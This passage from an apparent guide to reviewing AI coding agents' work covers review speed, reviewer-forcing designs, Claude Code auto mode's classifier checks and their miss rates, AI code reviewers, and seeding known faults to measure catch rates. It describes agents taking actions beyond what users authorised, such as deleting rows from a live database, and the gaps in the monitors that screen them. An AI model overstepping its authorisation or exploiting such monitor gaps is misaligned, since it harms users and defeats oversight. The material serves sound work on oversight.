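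5. **Run something.** Log in as one customer and try to open another customer's invoice by changing the number in the web address. If the change claims to fix a fault, run its new test on the old code, where it should fail.
6. **Decide and record why.** Approve the change, send it back or reject it, and note what the decision rests on: "Tried two customer accounts; did not test invoices from before 2024."

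Several of these checks come from GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, which also warns that agents often write functions that already exist elsewhere in a project. If the shop ends up with two tax calculations, someone may later correct only one. Reviewers can prevent this with a quick search of the project for code that does the same thing as each new function.

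GitHub's version of the procedure takes ten minutes. That may be enough to review a small change or to decide whether a larger one deserves a full review, but it's too short to read several hundred lines carefully. GitHub suggests asking for a smaller pull request if the change touches more than five unrelated files, if it has no plan or description, or if the reviewer can't state its purpose in one sentence.

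### A procedure for a written report

The same steps work for a report, although there are no automated tests. Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent whether a new courier is causing more refunds. The agent writes 12 well-organised pages saying that refunds rose by 40% in the month after the switch, and recommends ending the courier's contract.

The reviewer first asks whether the courier caused the increase in refunds. Restating the question this way makes it clear that the increase can't answer it without some comparison. The reviewer also notices that the report covers only two months and includes three pages on pricing that nobody requested. The reviewer can leave those pages for later or cut them.

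The riskiest statement in a report is usually the one that would change the decision if it were false. Here that is the claim that the courier caused the refunds, so the reviewer checks it against the shop's refund records before checking the spelling or the history of the delivery industry. If a claim cites an article, the reviewer finds the passage and confirms that it supports the claim, since a real article may not support it.

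Next, the reviewer recalculates the main figure. The shop gave 50 refunds in the first month and 70 in the second, which is indeed a 40% rise. But orders also rose from 1,000 to 1,400, so the refund rate was 5% in both months, and the report's recommendation could be unfounded even if all its numbers are correct.

The reviewer sends the report back, records the two refund rates, and asks for a comparison of refunds by courier. If the report had passed the earlier checks, the reviewer would also have needed to check a few minor claims chosen at random. An error in one of them would be a reason to check the rest.

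### How fast people can read code

The best-known figures on reading speed come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product over ten months ending in 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the results of 2,500 reviews. SmartBear, which sold the review software Cisco used, ran the study.

Reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines when a change was longer than 200 lines, or when they read faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour. SmartBear recommended reviewing about 200 lines at a time, and at most 400, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It also concluded that someone reviewing more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

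Defects per 1,000 lines is a misleading measure of how well people review. mikeconley.ca's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a critical reading of the study, notes that reviewers found defects at a fairly steady rate per hour, whatever the size of the change. At 15 defects an hour, a reviewer who spends an hour on 200 lines finds 75 defects per 1,000 lines, while one who spends an hour on 2,000 lines finds 7.5, despite working just as well. Large changes may therefore get worse reviews mainly because people don't give them enough time.

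The study has other weaknesses. It had no control group, and its defect figures come from a sample of 300 reviews, 61% of which found no defects. It also counted any change that would not have happened without the review as a defect, so many of the defects may have been minor. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius) examined 32 industrial and student reviews and found that 75% of the defects did not affect the software's visible behavior. Fixing them made the code easier to understand and modify.

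Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, provide better evidence that review speed matters. They analysed two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, and accounted for differences in developers' ability. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects in their code. But they were reviewing their own programs. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees compared reading an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting, so reviewers of agents' work may need to go even slower.

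SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* is more optimistic. It says a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70% to 90% of defects, but doesn't give a source for these percentages. Kemerer and Paulk's result suggests that the 80% catch rate in the shop's earlier calculations was generous, and that the shop should measure its own rate before relying on it.

### One large change or ten small ones

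Suppose an agent has written 2,000 lines for the invoice feature. The shop can review them as one pull request or ask the agent to split them into ten.

| | One change of 2,000 lines | Ten changes of 200 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time at 400 lines an hour | 5 hours | 30 minutes each, 5 hours in total |
| Reading time at 200 lines an hour | 10 hours | 1 hour each, 10 hours in total |
| Speed if the reviewer spends one hour per change | 2,000 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour |
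| Effect of a serious fault in one part | Delays all 2,000 lines | Delays that part and any that depend on it |

Splitting the change lets a reviewer who sets aside an hour review 200 lines properly. Reviewing the whole change in that hour would mean going at twice the speed at which SmartBear doubts that anyone is reading. Splitting also gives the reviewer natural places to rest. It doesn't save any reading time and, as in the earlier capacity calculation, may add some.

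Work divided for review should be split into pieces that make sense separately. For an invoice feature, one piece might store the invoices, another check who owns them, and a third add the button. Dividing the work by file could leave the reviewer with half of a function. Even a sensible split can hide a fault between two pieces, for example if the button's code and the invoice code each rely on the other to check ownership. Someone should therefore try out the complete feature before customers get it.

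The shop could reasonably set a normal limit of 200 lines per change and a maximum of 400, counting only lines that a person has to read. If an agent renames a function in 2,000 places, the reviewer can repeat the renaming with a standard tool and check that the results match. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, the shop's standard 20-minute review covers about 67 to 133 lines. A 200-line change therefore needs 30 to 60 minutes, which the shop has to allow for when it calculates how many changes its team can review.

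### Making reviewers think first

Limiting the size of a change gives people a chance to think about it, but they may still accept the agent's answer without thinking. Researchers have tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing, which means designing a system to make people think before they can accept its advice.

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

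| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs made people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes, but people still followed them almost half the time. The designs didn't significantly change accuracy across all the questions. They also didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than a 30-second wait.

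Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than those without forcing (2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64). They were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but the difference was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy demanding mental work, although this group significantly preferred the system without forcing. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the researcher Riva suggests that professionals making high-stakes decisions may tolerate this friction more readily than ordinary consumers.

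Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which showing only part of an explanation reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, describes a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In that study, three types of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations.

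The experiment closest to reviewing an agent's work is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), which gave 214 people writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate fault, such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

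Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, though, so asking reviewers which method they prefer isn't enough to choose between them. Doing both was no better than questioning the assumptions alone. For the invoice feature, a good question would be "What does this plan assume about who can open an invoice?"

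A code reviewer can't solve the whole task before looking at the agent's solution, but can at least restate the request first. Reading the code before the agent's summary may also help. In the Cisco study, reviewers found hardly any defects in code whose authors had added explanatory notes. SmartBear concluded that writing the notes had led the authors to find their own mistakes, whereas mikeconley.ca suggests that the notes may have made reviewers less critical. The second explanation is more worrying when an agent wrote the code, because an agent can produce notes without checking anything.

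The case for checklists rests more on reasoning than on experiments. SmartBear recommends them especially for catching omissions, which are hard to notice. An item such as "Can a customer open someone else's invoice?" reminds the reviewer to look for a missing check. SmartBear calls checklists the most effective way to eliminate frequent errors, but it offers no test of this and sells software for code review. People can also tick boxes by reflex, just as they approve permission prompts. Asking "Which two accounts did you use?" makes that harder, because the reviewer can't answer truthfully without having tried it.

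Requiring reviewers to give a reason for each approval has the same strengths and weaknesses. A colleague can verify a specific reason such as "the new test fails on the old code", but "looks good" is no evidence of a review. Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' documents believe that people review more carefully when they are personally accountable for the result, although this is one of the untested links in those documents.

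Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest forcing methods for the small share of decisions where they are likely to help. The shop could require a written prediction and a specific reason only for its ten high-risk changes a day. If two reviewers each spent two extra minutes on every such change, that would take 40 of the team's 220 spare minutes.

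## Using automated checks before or instead of a person

Even after sorting its work into tiers, the shop puts 57 low-risk changes a day into use without a person reading them, and its agents run far more commands than anyone could read carefully. Software can check all of these changes and commands, but how much passing a check proves depends on the kind of check.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
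|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, such as "block deletions on the live database" | Whether an action matches a pattern that someone wrote down | Harm in a form that nobody listed |
| Automated test | That the code gives the right answer in the tested cases | Other cases, and whether the code suits its purpose |
| Restricted environment (sandbox) | That the agent can't reach anything outside it | Whether the work done inside is any good |
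| Action classifier, an AI model that judges actions before they run | That an action probably fits what the user asked for | Dangerous actions that the model misjudges |
| AI reviewer of finished work | That a model looked for faults and reported what it found | Faults that the model overlooks |

Fixed rules can enforce only a small share of the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared these instructions with the permission rules that the software can enforce. A permission rule can block a command, a folder or a web domain, but it can't inspect content, so it can't enforce "never commit secrets". The paper used an automated method to estimate that built-in controls cover 16.6% of the instructions, and a hand-labelled sample suggested that the true share was lower.

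A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, which is why Willison would rather keep agents away from harmful tools and data than trust a model to spot misuse. OpenAI combines the two approaches in Codex. Most actions run inside the sandbox, and a separate AI agent reviews only those that would go outside it. In a March 2026 sample of OpenAI's own use, this reviewer approved 99.1% of requests and 99.93% of all actions went ahead, which implies that about 8% of actions reached the reviewer. Codex stopped for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval, according to OpenAI's announcement. These figures all measure convenience, and OpenAI tested safety separately on partly artificial cases because its real traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

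### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode puts several checks in sequence. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow, but auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
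2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because a developer can review them later in the project's history.
3. A fast check gives a yes-or-no answer on everything else, including most commands. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the fast check flags an action, a slower check reasons about it and then allows or blocks it.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Repeated blocks stop the agent and call a person. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the run.

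For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent might try to delete branches from the team's shared server. Auto mode should block this, because the deletion can't be undone and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It doesn't receive the results of earlier actions either. Anthropic tried including both, and the classifier did worse. Removing the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

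### Error rates

Anthropic published these results in March 2026. An overreaching action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Invented data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the fast check caught. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff because a tool that blocks one in 12 harmless actions would be very annoying.

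The 17% is nine misses out of 52. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The rate for harmless actions comes from 10,000 cases, so its interval is much narrower, roughly 0.3% to 0.5%.

The interval accounts only for random variation. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast check, so the classifier may do worse on new ones.

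In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the branch's history. Developers can probably prevent some of these mistakes by naming what the agent may delete or replace.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found a much worse figure. Among 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of those the user hadn't authorised. The test's tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so this result isn't comparable with the 17%. It also largely reflects step 2, since edits inside the project never reach the classifier. Whether such an edit counts as a miss depends on whether someone reviews it before it takes effect. An edit waiting in a pull request does no harm, but a running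 program might read a changed settings file immediately.

### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, described earlier, recorded what both the person and the classifier did with each dangerous command. The totals that Anthropic published are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
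| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone caught 89.0% of the commands. If either the classifier or a person could stop a command, they would have caught 943 (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone. Catching those six would have required everyone to answer every prompt.

People also helped less than their overall refusal rate suggests. They refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They caught six, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Some commands were probably hard for both people and the classifier to recognise, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and one or two that everybody missed could have produced the same gap.

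This is a poor argument against careful review, because many of the testers had probably stopped reading the prompts. A reviewer who caught half of the classifier's 116 misses would raise the combined catch rate to about 94.5%. Reviewers are more likely to catch that many if the software sends them a few important requests instead of hundreds of routine ones.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 for harm, using only sessions that its safety system had already flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database.

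The comparison could mislead because the flagged sessions may not be a fair sample of each mode. Suppose the two modes were equally safe, with 63 seriously harmful sessions out of 100,000 in each, and the safety system flagged all 63 in both. If it also flagged 937 harmless sessions in manual mode and 2,562 in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions that were seriously harmful would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode.

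Users also chose their mode, since auto mode did not become a default until August. Someone working on a live database may have kept manual approval because mistakes there are serious, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and the model that graded them could miss the same problems as the classifier. The result is consistent with the claim that auto mode is safer than manual approval as users ordinarily practice it, but it can't show how much safer.

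Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its March article calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully.

### What passing tests leave out

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often experts reject code that passes automated tests. Four maintainers (the developers responsible for a project) judged 296 AI-written pull requests for three public projects, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores solutions by running tests.

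Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so that 34% counted as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI changes was still about 24 percentage points below the automated tests' pass rate. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

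Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, which matters more to later developers than to customers. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, so current agents would probably do better. The maintainers also couldn't run the tests themselves.

Failing the tests was much stronger evidence than passing them. METR had maintainers review a few changes that had failed, covering 27 tasks, and the maintainers disagreed with the test results on only one. The shop can therefore send back any change that fails its tests without human review, but passing them shouldn't be enough to release a change to the payment code.

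### AI reviewers of finished code

An AI reviewer can look for problems that no test covers. The best evidence on how many it finds comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 changes from 98 public projects, each containing a bug that a person had later confirmed, and asked AI agents to review them without telling them there was a bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half.

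The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. A model from five months earlier identified 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those that people had missed. Each of its reviews cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the agent together would catch 82.1%. They added the half that people had caught to the 64.2% of the other half that the agent caught, and did not measure people working with AI. The human share is 50% only because the researchers chose equal numbers that people had caught and missed. Reviewers who see the agent's comments first may also look less hard for anything else.

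The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from one large company's private code. In that code, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of the wider system. The agents also did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of file, and on bug fixes.

When six leading models reviewed code, they opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described its intended behavior. Running the code might have exposed the mistake, but the models used only about 8% of their steps to run anything. OpenAI reports that a model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could explore the whole project and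 run code.

Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, which a reviewer can avoid by commenting on very little. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 known defects. AI judges rated as useful 78.0% of the comments made by Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, but it found only 8.1% of the defects. A team therefore shouldn't choose a tool just because its comments seem sensible. The best systems found about a third of the defects. This doesn't contradict the 71.9%, because they used older models than Opus 5 and the defects were different.

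Developers don't adopt most of the code changes that AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in public projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of people's. These figures aren't error rates, because developers may have rejected some good suggestions, but someone still had to deal with the suggestions that weren't adopted.

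AI reviewers are weakest on the files that contain agents' standing instructions. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), three AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised about such files. A mistake in these files can affect everything an agent does afterwards, so a person should read every change to them.

### Mistakes that models share

A second AI model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. An agent reviewing its own work is the least independent arrangement, and it seems to be common. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed an agent's code, and in 94% of them the same agent wrote and reviewed the code.

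Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, gave models identical work to judge, either in the conversation that produced it or in a new one. Models were more lenient in the original conversation, and in one test they were five times as likely to approve insecure code there. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. Starting the review in a new session is therefore a simple way to reduce this leniency.

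Using a different model probably helps too, but less than one might hope. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write 48 versions of the same program, using various models and three programming languages, and ran each version on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many versions had the same geometrical mistake. Human programmers also shared mistakes in the 1986 experiment that this one copied.

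Ron and colleagues also had three versions vote on each answer, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the original average, and voting works well when only one program is wrong. It can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The task tested language rather than code, and people can reasonably disagree about some of the answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped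 more between models that were more accurate or came from the same developer, so more accurate models won't necessarily be more independent.

One small experiment offers limited support for mixing models for review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents. One review by the model that had written the work and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the different model did about as well, so that model may simply have been a better reviewer. Some of the records were also unreliable.

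### Whether to drop human code review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that most changes no longer need a human reviewer because AI agents can look for defects, enforce conventions and explain changes more cheaply than people can. Monperrus also argues that requiring a person to review agents' code creates a queue, and that a reviewer under pressure will approve whatever looks right, so the review delays changes without properly checking them.

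The second half of this argument is strong. People approve dangerous commands, become more lenient with practice and run out of time, so requiring a person to approve everything guarantees very little. The first half depends on how many faults the AI reviewer misses. Yang and colleagues report that the best agent missed 28% of known bugs in public projects, and that agents missed more in private code. They conclude that the evidence supports removing human reviewers only for narrow, low-consequence changes. Pereira and colleagues likewise advise against letting AI reviewers decide what to merge.

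Monperrus suggests requiring several agents to agree before a merge. This would catch some of the errors that a single agent misses, but the number is limited because agents can make the same mistakes. Monperrus also acknowledges that teams could lose the informal conversations in which developers learn from one another, and proposes mentoring and working in pairs to replace them.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus would still have people review high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code, so the two sides are closer than the title suggests. They disagree about ordinary features and bug fixes, which Monperrus would leave to agents. Yang and colleagues found bug fixes especially hard for AI reviewers, whose odds of detecting a bug were about half those for new features. A team needs to know how many of these bugs a busy human reviewer would catch, but neither paper measures this.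 AI reviewers are improving quickly, so a team that keeps human review this year should test the decision again next year.

The shop's easiest decision is about the 57 low-risk changes that nobody reads. An AI reviewer wouldn't replace a person there, so anything it finds is a gain, but its comments take time to read. Opus 5 made about six per change in Yang and colleagues' tests, which would give the shop roughly 350 a day. At a minute each, they would take far more than the team's 220 spare minutes. Reading only the top three comments on each change would take at most 171 minutes, and in the public projects the top three identified about 63% of the bugs. The shop could also have the coding agent deal with the comments first, then rerun the tests.

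The ten high-risk changes should keep both human reviewers. An AI reviewer can still help with these, as long as the human reviewers read the code before opening the AI's comments. The right choice is less clear for the 18 medium-risk changes. The shop could keep one human reviewer for each until it has compared the human and AI reviewers' catch rates on its own code.

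## Testing whether reviewers are catching errors

The shop can't compare its human and AI reviewers until it knows each one's catch rate, the share of faulty changes that a reviewer stops. Its software records how many changes people review, how many they approve and how long they take, but the shop can't calculate the catch rate from these figures.

Suppose two developers each review 100 changes, ten of which are faulty, and each rejects five. The first rejects five faulty changes, while the second rejects five sound ones and approves all ten faulty ones. They have the same review count and approval rate, and may have taken the same time, but the first has a catch rate of 50% and the second 0%. To calculate a catch rate, the shop has to know how many faults there were, including the ones nobody noticed.

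### What the ordinary figures can show

The ordinary figures are still useful as warnings. Most of the patterns in this table come from Mitchell and colleagues, and each has at least one innocent explanation.

| Pattern | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A long run of approvals | The reviewer has stopped reading | The agent has improved |
| More reviews per person per day | Less time for each change | The changes are smaller |
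| Review time that doesn't rise with complexity | The reviewer skims long changes | The reviewer knows that part of the code well |
| No requests for more information when the stakes rise | The reviewer has stopped checking | The agent now supplies the evidence at the start |

How suspicious a run of approvals is depends on how often a careful reviewer would reject that kind of work. The careful reviewer in the earlier example rejected 97 of 1,000 changes, so the chance of them approving any given 60 in a row is about 1 in 450. If only 1% of changes were faulty and the reviewer wrongly rejected only 1% of the sound ones, that chance would be about 34%.

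Review time can show that a review was too fast to be careful. For example, a reviewer who approves a 400-line change after five minutes would have had to read 4,800 lines an hour, which is far too fast. A longer time doesn't prove that the review was careful, because a recorded two hours may include a lunch break.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, checked whether habituated reviewers wrote vaguer or more repetitive comments, which software could flag. They used the same 11,429 reviews in which approvals had risen with reviewers' experience. The comments did not become steadily less varied, informative, technical or constructive. Approval rates also tended to change before the amount of technical detail did, so the wording would have given little early warning.

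A more elaborate method did slightly better. The researchers converted the comments into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and trained a small model to tell whether five comments came from the earlier or later half of a reviewer's comments. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "later". On F1, the paper's main score, the model scored 0.74, only slightly above the 0.71 for always guessing "later". Even a much more accurate model would show only that a reviewer's comments had changed, which also happens when the reviewer moves to a different part of a project. Like the earlier study of these reviews, this one had no data on faults.

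### Planting known faults

A more direct test is to plant a known fault, called a seeded error, and see whether the reviewer catches it. In the shop, the seeded error might be a change to the invoice page that removes the check on who owns the invoice.

The shop's developers can make realistic seeds by putting back faults that once reached customers. A seed should pass the automated tests, since a change that fails them would normally go back to the agent before a person saw it. The shop also has to decide whether to plant seeds before its AI reviewer runs, which tests the AI reviewer and the person together, or afterwards, which tests the person alone.

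Approving a seed must do no harm. Anthropic's experiment changed only the displayed command, but a seeded pull request could reach customers if the team releases code automatically after a merge. The team can keep a private list of seeded changes and have its software block any merge on the list, whoever approved it. The block has to come after the reviewer's decision, because a failed check on the pull request would reveal the seed. If the software can't read the list, it should block all merges. Seeded code should also stay where other agents can't copy it.

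Reviewers should know that their organization plants faults, but not when. The timing should be random, because faults planted every Friday afternoon would measure only how well people review at that time.

The shop needs a scoring rule before it starts the test. A reviewer catches a seeded fault only by identifying it, so rejecting the change for another reason, such as a badly named function, doesn't count. The shop should also track how many good changes reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects every change will stop every fault.

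After the decision, the reviewer should learn whether they caught the seed and see where it was. But feedback on every change could backfire. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. People became much more willing to answer "nothing there" when targets were rare, and this shift was larger in studies that told them after each item whether they were right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. The shop should therefore report the results of seeds without sending a "no fault here" message after every sound change.

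### Projected threats in airport baggage

Airports have tested screeners with fake threats for more than 20 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the American aviation regulator's plans for Threat Image Projection, a system that shows screeners fake images of items such as guns and records their responses. Airports now typically project threats onto 1% to 4% of the X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who reports a threat learns immediately whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the projection, because the bag could also contain a real threat.

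*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether the scores reflect how well screeners catch real threats. It analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's projection score went with almost 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projections. The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners or periods, but they overstate how many real threats people catch.

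Some projected threats are too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images, and 34% of the images looked unrealistic in some way. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same images. The results suggest that visual flaws raised the detection rate by only about one percentage point, while leaving out the simpler, less cluttered bags lowered it by about ten. By analogy, where the shop puts a seed should matter more than whether the seed looks slightly odd, because a missing ownership check is much easier to notice in a ten-line change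 than in a 200-line one.

It is less clear whether projections make people better at finding real threats. Scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but that may be because the screeners became familiar with the images. The study also had no comparison group working without projections.

Laboratory results are mixed. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students searched for two rare letters among similar shapes. Adding images with known targets, or seeds, raised the students' detection rate for the ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. In an earlier experiment, seeding did not improve detection of a letter that never appeared among the seeds. A team that plants only payment faults might therefore make its reviewers better only at finding payment faults. The students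 also saw seeds far more often than airport screeners do, since one image in four was a seed.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases, or seeds, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Two-person screening is a demanding comparison, so this result doesn't show that seeds are useless. Still, the case for using seeds to measure how well reviewers catch errors is much stronger than the case for using them to help reviewers catch more.

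Seeds can also give reviewers false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only see threats as projections may assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no projection. Likewise, a developer who flags a strange line of code and learns it isn't a seed still has to find out what the line does.

### Calculating the catch rate

Suppose the shop plants one seed every working day for eight weeks, which makes 40 seeds among about 1,700 reviews. Reviewers catch 28, so the estimated catch rate is 70%. With only 40 seeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%.

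The shop can use this rate to estimate how many real faults its reviewers missed. If they found 14 real faults in the same eight weeks, and those were 70% of the total, about 20 existed (14 ÷ 0.7) and reviewers missed about six. The two ends of the interval give a range of three to 12 missed faults, but the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the number of faults found also depends on chance.

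This estimate assumes that seeds are as easy to find as real faults. If reviewers caught 70% of the seeds but only half of the real faults, there were 28 real faults and 14 escaped. Since airport projections are easier to catch than real threats, the shop should treat six escaped faults as an optimistic estimate. It can also check the estimate against later reports. If customers and developers find ten faults from those eight weeks, the seeds were probably too easy.

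Scoring individuals takes many more seeds. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. They needed about 100 projections per screener for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were challenging enough. Guidelines recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, which took between 159 and 324 projections, depending on the period. At one seed a day shared among six reviewers, the shop would need 600 working days to give each person 100, so it can use seeds to measure its team but not to rank its developers fairly.

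### Faults that a reviewer can't see

A reviewer can miss a seeded error without being careless. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for validating agents in drug development that treats human review as a safeguard to be tested. An organisation first assesses how risky the agent would be without human review, then tests whether reviewers have enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm.

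One of their examples is an agent that ranks possible sites for a clinical trial. If one step fails to pass on the sites' current capacity, the final ranking may look plausible but be misleading. A reviewer who sees only the ranking can't tell that anything is missing. But an early approval gives the reviewer little control over what the agent does afterwards.

For each seeded error that a reviewer missed, the shop should therefore check whether the reviewer had the evidence to find it. If not, the shop needs to improve what it shows reviewers, and extra training would not help. *VITAL* doesn't yet show that this kind of testing improves review. Burugupalli and colleagues demonstrated *VITAL* on four drug-development tasks but did not measure reviewers' catch rates. They describe their numerical risk scores as illustrative, and a milder set of weights moved three of the four tasks to a lower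 risk category.

### Sampling work that nobody read

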